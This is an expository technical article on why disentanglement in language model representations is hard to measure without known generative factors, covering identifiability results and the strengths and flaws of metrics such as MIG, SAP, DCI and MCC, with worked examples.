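# Measuring disentanglement in language model representations when the generative factors are unknown

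## Disentanglement, and why the generative factors of real text are unknown

A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes from an input and uses in its place. Researchers call a representation disentangled when separate parts of it encode separate factors of variation in the data. For example, one number might encode the position of an object in a picture and another its size, or one part might encode the tense of a sentence and another its topic. An entangled representation mixes the factors, so that each number depends on several of them. The idea developed mostly in research on images, and even there it had no agreed formal definition, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Most researchers share the intuition that a change in one underlying factor should change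 one part of the representation and leave the rest unchanged.

*Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) lists the hoped-for benefits of disentanglement, which are better predictions, less need for training data, easier interpretation and fairer decisions. Locatello and colleagues looked for the reduced need for training data but did not find it in the models they trained. For language models, the main attraction is control. If one part of the representation encodes only sentiment, an engineer should be able to change the sentiment of the output without changing anything else.

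Measuring disentanglement directly requires knowing the generative factors, the underlying variables that together determine each data point. When a computer program draws the images, the factors are the program's settings, which are known. Nobody knows the factors for real text, so researchers report proxy scores, which they can compute without the true factors and offer as evidence of disentanglement.

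### Activation vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers build on. People who ask whether a language model's representation is disentangled usually mean these vectors or some recoding of them. A single coordinate of the raw vectors often responds to many unrelated things, so the raw coordinates are poor candidates for single factors.

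A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts an attribute from the activation vector. To probe for past tense, a researcher collects sentences of known tense, records the activation vector *h* of each, and fits weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for past-tense sentences and low for the others. If the probe works on new sentences, the vector contains tense in a form that a weighted sum can recover. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, and the method requires the researcher to choose the attribute in advance.

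Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. As Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, describe them, an encoder turns the activation vector into a longer vector, nearly all of whose entries are zero for any given input, and a decoder rebuilds the original from it:

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

Each *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction from a learned dictionary, and each *a*ᵢ, called a latent, is the strength of that direction in the current input. Training favors accurate reconstruction of the vectors and few active latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers dictionaries of about 16,000 and 64,000 entries for Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Researchers hope that each latent will match one concept, but the training objective has no term for this, so someone still has to check whether a latent corresponds to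 anything.

### What it would mean to recover the factors

Most of the theory assumes that data are generated in two steps. Some process draws a vector of factors *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d). A map *g*, hidden from the learner, then turns the factors into an observation, *x* = *g*(*z*). An encoder *f* receives only *x* and outputs a code *f*(*x*), which should recover the factors.

Researchers do not require *f*(*g*(*z*)) to equal *z* exactly, because the factors' order and units are arbitrary. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) sets out three standards that researchers use. The strictest allows the code only to reorder and rescale the factors. A looser one also allows each factor to pass through its own smooth, invertible function. The loosest accepts any invertible linear mixture, *Az* + *b*. Such a mixture loses no information, but it can blend every factor into every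 coordinate, so a representation can meet this standard and still be thoroughly entangled.

Identifiability is the question of whether the data could ever determine the factors, up to harmless changes of this kind. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, define a model as identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. In their example of a model that is not identifiable, a computer simulates a coin by drawing a Gaussian number with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reporting heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and no number of tosses can distinguish them. A better fitting method would not help, because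 identifiability is a property of the model.

When a program renders images, the generative factors *z* are known. The *dSprites* dataset (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) consists of small black-and-white images, each showing a single shape. The program varied the shape (square, ellipse or heart), its scale (6 values), its orientation (40), its horizontal position (32) and its vertical position (32). Colour is listed as a sixth factor, though it is always white. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images, and the factors are independent by construction. The file stores the factor values with each image, so a researcher can look up the same heart in the same place, one size larger.

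When *z* is known, one can ask how the code relates to it, and "disentangled" can then refer to three different properties. Carbonneau and colleagues call them modularity, compactness and explicitness; other authors call them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, whose initials give the DCI scores their name. A code is modular if each part carries at most one factor, compact if each factor sits in only one part, and explicit if one can recover the factor values from it, preferably with a simple method.

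A code can easily have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the factors are size and position. The code (size, size, position) is modular but not compact. A single number that interleaves the digits of size and position is compact, since each factor is encoded in one dimension, but it is not modular. A code that records only size is modular but not explicit, because position cannot be recovered from it.

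Compactness may not be desirable. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of an angle. If it is stored as one number from 0 to 360 degrees, 359° and 1° are far apart in the code even though the corresponding pictures are nearly identical. Storing the sine and cosine instead removes this gap but spreads one factor over two coordinates. Attributes of language are seldom simpler than an angle, so a metric that requires one coordinate for each attribute may rate a sensible representation poorly.

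### Why data alone cannot fix the factors

In general, neither a learner nor a score can do without the recorded factors, however much data it has. Two Gaussian variables are enough to show why.

Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2,  *v* = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2

Both new variables are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of *z*₂ and *z*₁, which is 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so *u* and *v* are again two independent standard Gaussians. This also follows from the joint density, which is proportional to exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2) and so depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change.

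One program could sample a size *z*₁ and a brightness *z*₂ and draw a disc with them. Another could sample *u* and *v*, compute *z*₁ = (*u* − *v*)/√2 and *z*₂ = (*u* + *v*)/√2, and then run the same drawing routine. The two programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. An encoder that outputs size and brightness is perfectly disentangled with respect to the first program and completely entangled with respect to the second. Felhi (2023), in *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, uses this case to explain why a search for independent factors may not find the intended ones. A score computed only from the pictures and the codes must also be the same under both programs, although the correct score differs.

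For linear mixtures, the Gaussian case is exceptional, because independent non-Gaussian factors can be recovered. A sum of independent non-Gaussian variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so a learner can find the original factors by searching for the least Gaussian directions. Independent component analysis works this way, and Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof that it succeeds back to the 1950s.

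Independence no longer identifies the factors once the map *g* may be nonlinear. Darmois gave a construction that shows this in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised it in 1999. The construction turns any two related quantities, such as the age and height of children, into independent ones. It replaces height with the child's height percentile among children of the same age. That percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every age, so it is independent of age, and age and percentile together still determine height. The same method works if age is replaced by an arbitrary blend, such as age in months plus height in centimetres, and the percentile is computed among children with the same total. The total and the new percentile are also independent, and together they determine both age and height. Almost any blend works as the starting point, so independence cannot single out the right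 one.

Locatello and colleagues turned this into a theorem about disentanglement. If *z* has two or more independent factors with a density, then there are infinitely many invertible maps φ such that φ(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*, but every coordinate of φ(*z*) depends on every coordinate of *z* almost everywhere. For factors spread uniformly between 0 and 1, one such map converts each factor to a standard Gaussian by matching percentiles, rotates by 45 degrees as above, and converts back. It sends the point (0.84, 0.50) to about (0.76, 0.24). Raising only the second factor, to (0.84, 0.84), changes both new coordinates, giving about (0.92, 0.50). Like the original factors, the new coordinates are independent and uniform.

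*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinitely many samples, where ordinary supervised methods do find the right answer. The theorem covers only factors that are independent of one another, though its authors expect it to extend to dependent ones. It also concerns arbitrary generators. Real generators may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit, so recovery might still work in practice for some data.

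Locatello and colleagues tested how far this holds in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. They used six methods, all variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that encodes each input as a few noisy latent variables and reconstructs the input from them. The random seed and the tuning settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did. They also found no way to pick out the good models without looking at the true factors, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset.

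Any solution requires an additional assumption. Felhi cites work by Rolinek and colleagues showing that standard variational autoencoders behave much like principal component analysis, which takes the direction of greatest variance first. This fixes the axes when the factors contribute unequal variance, but the rotation problem remains when they contribute equally. It also assumes that meaningful factors coincide with directions of large variance. The proofs that Hyvärinen and colleagues review instead assume that the factors evolve over time independently of one another, that some observed side variable shifts their distributions, or that *g* belongs to a restricted family.

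None of these transfers easily to a language model. Text is a sequence, but tense, topic and tone are unlikely to change independently of one another over a paragraph. The simplest proof that uses side variables requires more distinct conditions than the data have dimensions. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers, used as is, would require more than 4,096 conditions, each shifting the hidden factors differently.

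### What is different about text

With images, researchers get around the impossibility result by recording the factors. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, explain that the usual scores require a set of factors, the possible values of each, and, for every value, examples that share it while everything else varies. They found no comparable dataset for text, so they created their own. Others have created synthetic activations, as in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which has 16,384 known features. In both cases, the factors are known for the synthetic data but not for text that people wrote.

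A person who writes a sentence leaves no record of the values of its generative factors. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers do not even agree on how people combine meaning, grammar and word choice when they produce language, so there is no accepted format for such a record.

There is also no agreed level of description. The topic of an article could be "economics", "interest rates" or "the June decision of one central bank". Felhi calls the factors behind textual content "ill-defined" and hard to capture in a simple probability distribution. Even Zhang and colleagues, who built one of their corpora from a small grammar, had to choose a level. They counted each part of speech as one factor, but remarked that one could just as well split nouns into subjects and objects. Their grammar also differs from images in that a factor can be absent. Every picture of a shape has a position, but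 many sentences have no adjective, so the factor "adjective" has no value there.

It is tempting to treat this as ignorance that better linguistics might cure. Joshi and colleagues have an example that suggests otherwise, because in it the generator is completely understood. Current flows through a resistor and heats it, and sensors record the circuit. Four quantities influence the readings: the temperature *T*, the resistance *R*, the current *I* and the voltage *V*. Two laws tie them together:

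*R* = *R*₀(1 + α(*T* − *T*₀)),  *V* = *IR*

Here *R*₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature *T*₀, and α is a constant of the material. Only two of the four variables (temperature, current, resistance and voltage) can vary freely. For example, if *R*₀ is 10 ohms at 20°C and α is 0.004 per degree, a temperature of 45°C and a current of 2 amperes fix the resistance at 11 ohms and the voltage at 22 volts.

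The list (*T*, *I*) determines all four variables, and Joshi and colleagues consider it as valid a list of generative factors as the full four. (*R*, *V*) would also work, as would every other pair except (*T*, *R*), where one variable repeats the information in the other. If a learner with no built-in knowledge of Ohm's law finds a feature that tracks voltage, that feature captures a real quantity, but it will look entangled if the official list is (*T*, *I*), because voltage depends on both. Which list is appropriate depends on what one wants to do with it, so it can't be determined from the representation alone.

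Factors in language often depend on each other in this way. In English, the subject and tense together determine the form of the verb "to be", much as current and resistance determine voltage. A valid list of factors could include the verb form or leave it out.

Weaker dependencies between factors also cause problems. Carbonneau and colleagues mention a collection of fruit pictures in which type and colour are distinct concepts but are correlated in the data. Attributes of text are often correlated too. For example, news reports tend to use the past tense, and product reviews carry more sentiment than encyclopedia entries. Mueller and colleagues observe that if two attributes always occur together, no method can separate them without further assumptions, although a few examples in which they occur separately are enough in principle. Such correlations make a disentanglement score hard to interpret,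 because when part of a representation responds to both attributes, the cause may be either the representation or the sample of text.

With dSprites, a researcher could settle the question by retrieving an image that differs in a single factor. This isn't possible with text, where changing one property often changes others. Putting "She walked home yesterday" into the present tense means removing "yesterday", and turning a complaint into praise usually changes the facts it reports. People can write pairs of sentences that come close to differing in one factor, but each pair depends on someone's judgement about what should stay the same.

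The last difference is the number of factors. Only shape, scale, orientation and position vary in dSprites. Mueller and colleagues label their sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, which is more than is usual in the field, and compare these four concepts with activation vectors that have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Most of what those coordinates encode has no label, so a latent that seems to encode only tense may also encode many things nobody labelled. Labelled examples are often scarce too. Joshi and colleagues describe evaluations of a Llama model, whose activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, on a few hundred labelled texts. With so many coordinates and so few texts, some coordinate will correlate with almost any label by chance.

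### What researchers use instead

Researchers use concepts in place of the unknown factors. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, define a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. In one of their experiments, on a collection of short biographies, the concepts are gender, with two labels, and profession, with 28. They acknowledge that the image scores assume known factors and ideally one dimension for each, and that these assumptions do not hold for concepts learned from natural data. A concept in this sense is a way of labeling the data, and it may not have been a variable in the process that produced the text or be something the model treats as a unit.

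The most common labels are sentiment and topic. Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics*, tabulate several dozen attempts to organise the representations of text by attribute. Sentiment is at the top of the table, which also includes topic, tense, negation, formality and truthfulness. These labels are easy to get because people already rate products and file articles under headings. But *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2020) points out that labels typically exist only for the "style" part of a text, such as its sentiment or the personality of its author, and not for its content. A study that claims to separate style from content therefore has to assume that whatever the style label misses is content. It also has to assume that sentiment is not part of what the text says, which seems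 doubtful for a restaurant review.

Linguistic annotation provides finer-grained factors, such as parts of speech, syntactic roles (subject, object) and semantic roles (who did what to whom). Felhi takes syntactic roles as the factors and checks whether separate latents control the words that fill them. Linguists defined these categories carefully, and software can assign them to any amount of text, but using them assumes that the model divides language where a particular grammar does. The boundaries between categories are not always clear even in theory. Felhi notes that some methods keep word order out of the "meaning" part of the representation to push it into the "syntax" part, so "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" receive the same meaning.

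Meaning as a whole is hard to label because it has no short list of values, so researchers use similarity instead. People rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and the evaluator checks whether the "meaning" parts of their representations are close when the ratings are high. For syntax, a parser can replace the human raters. It produces a grammatical tree for each sentence, and the distance between two sentences is the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Felhi uses such a tree edit distance to evaluate a model that combines the syntax of one sentence with the meaning of another. The output should be closer in structure to the sentence that supplied the syntax. Measuring similarity removes the need for a list of factors, but it assumes that a single number can represent all the ways two sentences differ in meaning. Two pairs can get the same rating for unrelated reasons,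 and the measure would not penalize a representation that confuses those reasons.

Named entities have attributes that can be labelled from facts instead of judgements. For example, anyone can look up a city's country, continent and main language. RAVEL, a benchmark built on such attributes, tests whether one can change what a model says about one attribute of an entity without changing its other answers. The labels are about as objective as labels for text can be, but the attributes are not independent, since a city's country nearly always determines its continent. They also describe only the entities in a text, which are a small part of what varies between texts. The score can also be hard to interpret. In results for Pythia-160M in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the RAVEL score stayed between 0.495 and 0.500 while the training budget of the sparse autoencoders rose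 tenfold. The extra training may have had no effect on disentanglement, or it may have had an effect that the score does not measure.

A language model can also supply the concepts. In automated interpretation, an evaluator collects passages on which one latent of a sparse autoencoder is active and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. The evaluator then tests the description by asking a model to predict, from the description alone, which new passages will activate the latent. This method needs no predefined list of concepts and scales to dictionaries with tens of thousands of entries. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) explains that evaluators rely on such proxies because the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so nobody can check directly how well an autoencoder has found them. The method assumes that a useful latent is one that an English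 sentence can describe, but a latent that mixes tense with topic can also be described well, for example as "past-tense verbs in sports reports".

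## Scores that match dimensions to labelled factors

When the data has labels, the most direct test of disentanglement is to compare every latent with every labelled factor. The mutual information gap (MIG), separated attribute predictability (SAP), DCI and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) all work this way. Each starts from a table with one row per latent and one column per factor, where each entry measures how closely the two are related. An ideal code produces one large entry in each column and no more than one in any row. The scores differ in how they calculate the entries and how they reduce the table to a number.

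The formulas can be applied to text unchanged, with sentiment and tense replacing size and position as factors, but the scores may not mean the same thing. In the formulas, *c*₁, …, *c*_L are the latents and *z*₁, …, *z*_K are the factors, or the concept labels that stand in for them.

### MIG and SAP: the best latent against the runner-up

MIG uses mutual information, *I*(*c*; *z*), which is the average amount that knowing *c* reduces one's uncertainty about *z*. For each factor, the evaluator finds the latent with the highest mutual information, *c*₍₁₎, and the one with the second highest, *c*₍₂₎. The score is the difference between them, divided by the factor's total uncertainty or entropy *H*(*z*) and averaged over factors:

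MIG = (1/*K*) Σₖ [*I*(*c*₍₁₎; *z*ₖ) − *I*(*c*₍₂₎; *z*ₖ)] / *H*(*z*ₖ)

The mutual information gap, introduced in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), is the difference between the information that the best and second-best latents supply about a factor, divided by the factor's entropy. It uses the difference because a single factor can share a lot of information with several latents. For example, if half the sentences are in the past tense and half in the present, tense has an entropy of 1 bit. If the best latent supplies 0.7 bits about tense and the second-best supplies 0.2, the gap is 0.5.

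Mutual information has to be estimated, usually from counts. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes one common procedure, which sorts each latent's values on 10,000 data points into 20 bins and treats the bins as categories. Binning assumes nothing about the shape of the relationship between latent and factor, so a latent that encodes a factor nonlinearly scores as well as one that encodes it linearly. However, Carbonneau and colleagues point out that the result depends on how fine the bins are.

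SAP takes the same kind of gap, but between prediction scores. For every latent and factor, the evaluator predicts the factor from that latent alone and records how well this works as *S*ᵢₖ. For a continuous factor, *S*ᵢₖ is the *R*² of a linear regression, the share of the factor's variance that the latent explains. For a categorical factor it is a classification accuracy. With *S*₍₁₎ₖ and *S*₍₂₎ₖ as the two highest values for factor *k*,

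SAP = (1/*K*) Σₖ [*S*₍₁₎ₖ − *S*₍₂₎ₖ]

Text labels are nearly always categories, so a latent that carries no information about a label can still predict it correctly by chance. If the label has two equally common values, such a latent is right about half the time. Unless the evaluator corrects for chance, the highest possible SAP is therefore about 0.5 for that label and about 0.96 for a label with 28 equally common values.

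Both gaps fall to zero when two latents carry the same factor equally well. The paper that introduced SAP, *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), warns that a low score therefore does not rule out good disentanglement, and suggests grouping correlated latents before taking the difference. Neither score can detect a latent that carries several factors, because each is computed from one column of the table at a time. In *FAVAE* (2019), strong regularisation on a simple dataset of movements towards a goal pushed the goal position and both properties of the curve into one latent, and MIG went up. The paper excluded such models by hand. In the terms used earlier, MIG and SAP measure compactness, and a single number that interleaves the digits of two factors would score very well on MIG.

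### DCI: reading the table by rows and by columns

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, score the table's rows and columns separately. For each factor *j*, they train a regressor to predict the factor from all the latents, then extract the importance *R*ᵢⱼ of each latent *i* to that prediction. With a lasso, a linear regression whose penalty pushes small weights to zero, the importance is the size of the latent's weight. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it is the share of the trees' splits that use the latent.

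Disentanglement measures how concentrated each row is. Dividing a row by its sum gives proportions *P*ᵢⱼ, and the score for latent *i* is one minus their entropy:

*D*ᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log_K *P*ᵢⱼ,  *D* = Σᵢ ρᵢ*D*ᵢ

Here ρᵢ is the latent's share of all the importance in the table, so latents that predict nothing hardly count. Using *K* as the base of the logarithm makes *D*ᵢ equal to 1 when a latent matters for one factor only and 0 when it matters equally for all of them. Completeness does the same for columns, with proportions *Q*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1 over the latents:

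*C*ⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ *Q*ᵢⱼ log_L *Q*ᵢⱼ,  *C* = (1/*K*) Σⱼ *C*ⱼ

Informativeness, the third part, is how accurately the regressors predict the factors.

Suppose a code has three latents, the labels are sentiment and tense, and the regressors give these importances:

| Latent | Sentiment | Tense | Proportions within the row | *D*ᵢ | Weight ρᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.89, 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
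| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.11, 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

For the first latent the entropy is −0.89 log₂ 0.89 − 0.11 log₂ 0.11, which is about 0.50, so *D*₁ is also about 0.50. The weighted average is 0.45 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.45. Each column contains 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, whose entropy to base 3 is 0.58, so completeness is about 0.42 for both labels. These scores are low for a code that most people would call fairly well separated. Small importances raise entropy sharply, so an importance of 0.1 in the wrong column halves the latent's score.

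The result also depends on which concepts someone has labelled. Suppose a researcher adds topic as a third label, and the three latents have importances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for it. Disentanglement drops from 0.45 to about 0.22, although neither the model nor its code has changed. With only one label, as in many text datasets, disentanglement is undefined because every row has a single entry and the logarithm has base 1.

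Completeness has a similar problem with width, because its logarithm uses the number of latents as its base. A concept spread evenly over three latents out of three scores 0, but one spread evenly over 64 coordinates of a 4,096-number activation vector scores 0.5, even though few people would consider that halfway to being in a single coordinate.

Redundant codes show how DCI differs from the gap scores. Carbonneau and colleagues built codes that store each of several angles in more than one latent, with no mixing between angles. They used random forests for DCI:

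| How the code stores each angle | MIG | SAP | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a cosine and a sine | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| As two copies | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| As four copies | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

All three codes are perfectly modular, but only the DCI disentanglement score reflects this. This is a reason to prefer DCI for language models, where an attribute probably occupies several coordinates.

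The main weakness of DCI is that its scores depend on the regressor as well as the code. Eastwood and Williams tested the scores on rendered images of a teapot with five known factors. The code from principal component analysis had a disentanglement of 0.29 with the lasso and 0.50 with the random forest. β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with stronger regularisation, scored 0.66 and 0.90. The ordinary variational autoencoder scored slightly higher than β-VAE with the lasso but lower with the random forest. One therefore can't compare DCI scores from papers that used different regressors.

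In cases like the Gaussian example of size and brightness, Eastwood and Williams consider only the informativeness score valid, because the disentanglement and completeness scores depend on which rotation the model happened to learn.

### Explicitness: how hard the information is to extract

A small linear probe and a large neural network can give very different pictures of how informative the same code is. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, turned this into a score of its own. They train a series of probes of increasing capacity κ₁, …, κ_T, for example decision trees of increasing depth, and plot the error of each. Let *A* be the area between this curve and its own lowest level, up to the capacity at which it gets there. Let ℓ_b be the error of a baseline that ignores the code, and ℓ* the lowest error possible. Explicitness for a factor is

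*E* = 1 − *A* / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)]

and the overall score is the average over factors. The denominator is the area under a straight line that falls from the baseline error to the best possible one.

For example, suppose trees of depth 1 to 5 have errors of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, with a baseline error of 1 and a best possible error of 0. The curve reaches its lowest level at depth 3, and the area above that level is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The denominator is ½ × 4 × 1 = 2, so *E* is about 0.88. The final error of 0.2 affects informativeness, not *E*. If the errors were 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, *E* would be 0 even though the deepest tree reaches the best possible error.

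With this addition, the scores correspond to identifiability theory's standards of recovery. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if a code has as many latents as there are factors, and disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1, then it recovers the factors up to their order and an invertible function of each. If explicitness is also 1 and the simplest probe is linear, the code recovers the factors up to order and sign. If only informativeness and explicitness equal 1, the code may be any invertible linear mixture of the factors. The proof assumes that a latent has zero importance only if the probe ignores it. Some common measures of importance violate this assumption because they average over inputs, so a latent that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can score zero.

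Width affects explicitness too. On an image dataset with seven factors, an autoencoder with 7 latents had an explicitness of 0.71, and one with 500 latents had 0.93. Linear probes on a wider code have more parameters and start from a lower error. Eastwood and colleagues therefore also report a size score, *S* = *K*/*L*, where 1 is ideal. For four concepts in a vector of 4,096 numbers, *S* would be about 0.001, so a high explicitness for a language model's activations may be due in large part to their width.

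### MCC, with and without one-to-one matching

MCC is the simplest of the four, and the usual choice in work on identifiability. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. The evaluator computes the correlation between every factor and every latent, ignores the signs, and pairs factors with latents so that the total is as large as possible and no latent serves twice:

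MCC = (1/*K*) max_π Σⱼ |corr(*z*ⱼ, *c*_π(j))|

Here π ranges over all one-to-one assignments of latents to factors, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly. Pearson correlation measures straight-line relationships, while Spearman (rank) correlation also captures curves that only rise or only fall.

The second version drops the one-to-one condition and matches each factor to the latent that correlates with it best, so several factors can share a latent. Mueller and colleagues use this version, alongside DCI, for concepts in language models. Its score is never lower than the first version's, because every one-to-one assignment is still allowed. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses this fact to treat the unconstrained match as an upper bound when comparing sparse autoencoders.

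How much the one-to-one condition matters depends on the code. Suppose sentiment and tense are independent with equal variance, one latent is their standardised sum, and the other is noise. The first latent correlates at 0.71 with each concept. One-to-one matching has to assign the noise latent to one of the concepts, so MCC is about 0.35. Unconstrained matching can use the first latent for both, so it gives 0.71 even though the code doesn't separate the concepts. With thousands of latents, there is usually a second choice nearly as good as the first, so the difference shrinks. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares the two kinds of matching on pairs of dictionaries for Pythia-160M, using the similarity of directions instead of correlations, and finds the unconstrained average only slightly higher.

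Even with one-to-one matching, MCC can be well above 0 when the latents mix the factors evenly. In the code that rotates two independent Gaussian factors by 45 degrees, both latents are equally related to both factors, so MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement are all 0, but MCC is 0.71. For an even mixture of four factors, MCC is still 0.5. An MCC of 0.7 is therefore a weak result when there are two factors and a better one when there are many.

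Categorical labels can lower the highest correlation a latent can reach. If a latent tracks sentiment perfectly on a continuous, normally distributed scale, but the label records only whether the sentiment is positive or negative, their correlation is 0.80 rather than 1. Labels with several unordered values must be split into yes-or-no columns before their correlation with a latent can be computed. This split creates dependent factors. For example, three equally common tenses become three columns with a correlation of −0.5 between each pair.

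### Entangled codes with high scores

Theoretical objections to these scores soon followed. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, required a score to be high for every code that has the property in question and low for every code that lacks it. They found counterexamples to both requirements for DCI and for SAP.

DCI can give a high disentanglement score to a code that barely represents one of the factors. Suppose the importances are (1, 0) for the first latent and (0.01, 0.09) for the second. The second latent mixes the factors a little, but it accounts for so little of the total importance that its weight is small, and the score is 0.957. DCI can also give a much lower score when each latent mostly represents one factor. With 11 factors and 11 latents, if each latent has 80 per cent of its importance on its own factor and 2 per cent on each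 of the others, the score is 0.6, because the ten small leftovers add up to a lot of entropy. This matters more as researchers label more concepts.

SAP fails because it uses linear regression. If each latent is the fifteenth power of one factor, the code separates the factors perfectly, but the score is only 0.32. SAP can also score too high. Sepliarskaia and colleagues take two latents that each encode one factor, add a third that is the sum of the factors' twenty-fifth powers, and report a score of 0.98. Calculating *R*² directly for uniform factors gives a score of about 0.90, which is still high given that each factor affects two latents.

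MIG passed both of their tests, which were based on the property that a change in one factor should move only one latent. A representation can have this property even if one of its latents carries several factors.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, found two further problems. One is that unconstrained matching can use the same latent for two factors. In their example, the data are blue and yellow squares and circles. One latent is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles and random for the rest, so it predicts both colour and shape with 75 per cent accuracy. A second latent is noise. If the second latent comes to predict shape with 70 per cent accuracy, MIG, SAP and DCI all go down, even though the code has moved towards having one latent per factor.

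The other problem is that some information exists only in combinations of latents. Suppose one latent records whether the subject of a sentence is singular and another records whether the verb is. If all four combinations are equally common, neither latent alone carries information about whether subject and verb agree, but together they determine it. A score that compares latents with factors one pair at a time misses this. Detecting it requires training a nonlinear classifier on all the latents except the matched one. Mahon and colleagues propose this as a separate score.

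Because the scores miss different flaws, they often rank real models differently. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAE with 36 combinations of settings on each of two image datasets and ranked the resulting models by each score. For many pairs of scores, the rankings were only weakly correlated, and for some they were negatively correlated.

### Constructed encoders: separating the score from the model

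A trained model may get a low score because training failed or because the score is flawed. Joshi and colleagues rule out the first explanation by using constructed encoders instead of trained ones. They draw factors from a known distribution and compute the code from them with a formula, so they know exactly how the code relates to the factors, and any wrong result comes from the score itself. One encoder only rescales each factor, another mixes them all linearly, and others drop factors, duplicate them or output pure noise. Most of their experiments use five factors and 1,000 samples, repeated with five random seeds. Carbonneau and colleagues used constructed codes earlier, but only with independent factors.

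Joshi and colleagues focus on MCC, DCI disentanglement and the *R*² of a probe that predicts the factors from the whole code. Papers report MCC most often. Of 62 conference papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis from 2020 to 2025, 25 reported MCC, 9 reported *R*² and 2 reported DCI.

Joshi and colleagues test four properties that a trustworthy score should have. It should depend only on the encoder, and not on how strongly the factors correlate with each other. It should be perfect when the code recovers every factor that can vary freely, and less than perfect when one of those is missing. It should not change when extra latents leave the quality of recovery the same. And it should be close to zero for a code unrelated to the data. None of the three scores has all four properties. They consider all three scores reliable when the factors are independent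 and the code has exactly one latent per factor, but text meets neither condition. Their experiments also don't cover categorical factors, so applying the results to labels such as tense involves some extrapolation.

Despite this, the scores have spread to large pretrained models. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentVerse, a tool for biomedical embeddings that reports DCI, MIG and SAP for any vectors and labels a user uploads.

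**Correlated factors.** One of the derivations by Joshi and colleagues shows how correlation raises MCC. There are three factors with equal variance. The first is independent of the others and has a latent to itself. The second and third have correlation ρ with each other, and the remaining two latents are both equal to their sum. Each of these latents then has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with both factors, so

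MCC = ⅓ [1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2)]

MCC is 0.80 for independent factors, 0.91 for ρ = 0.5, and 0.98 for ρ = 0.9. The code is equally bad in all three cases, since two of its latents are identical and it cannot distinguish the second factor from the third. For milder mixtures, in which each latent weights one of the two factors more heavily, MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches +1 or −1. In the experiments, entangled encoders scored as high as 0.97.

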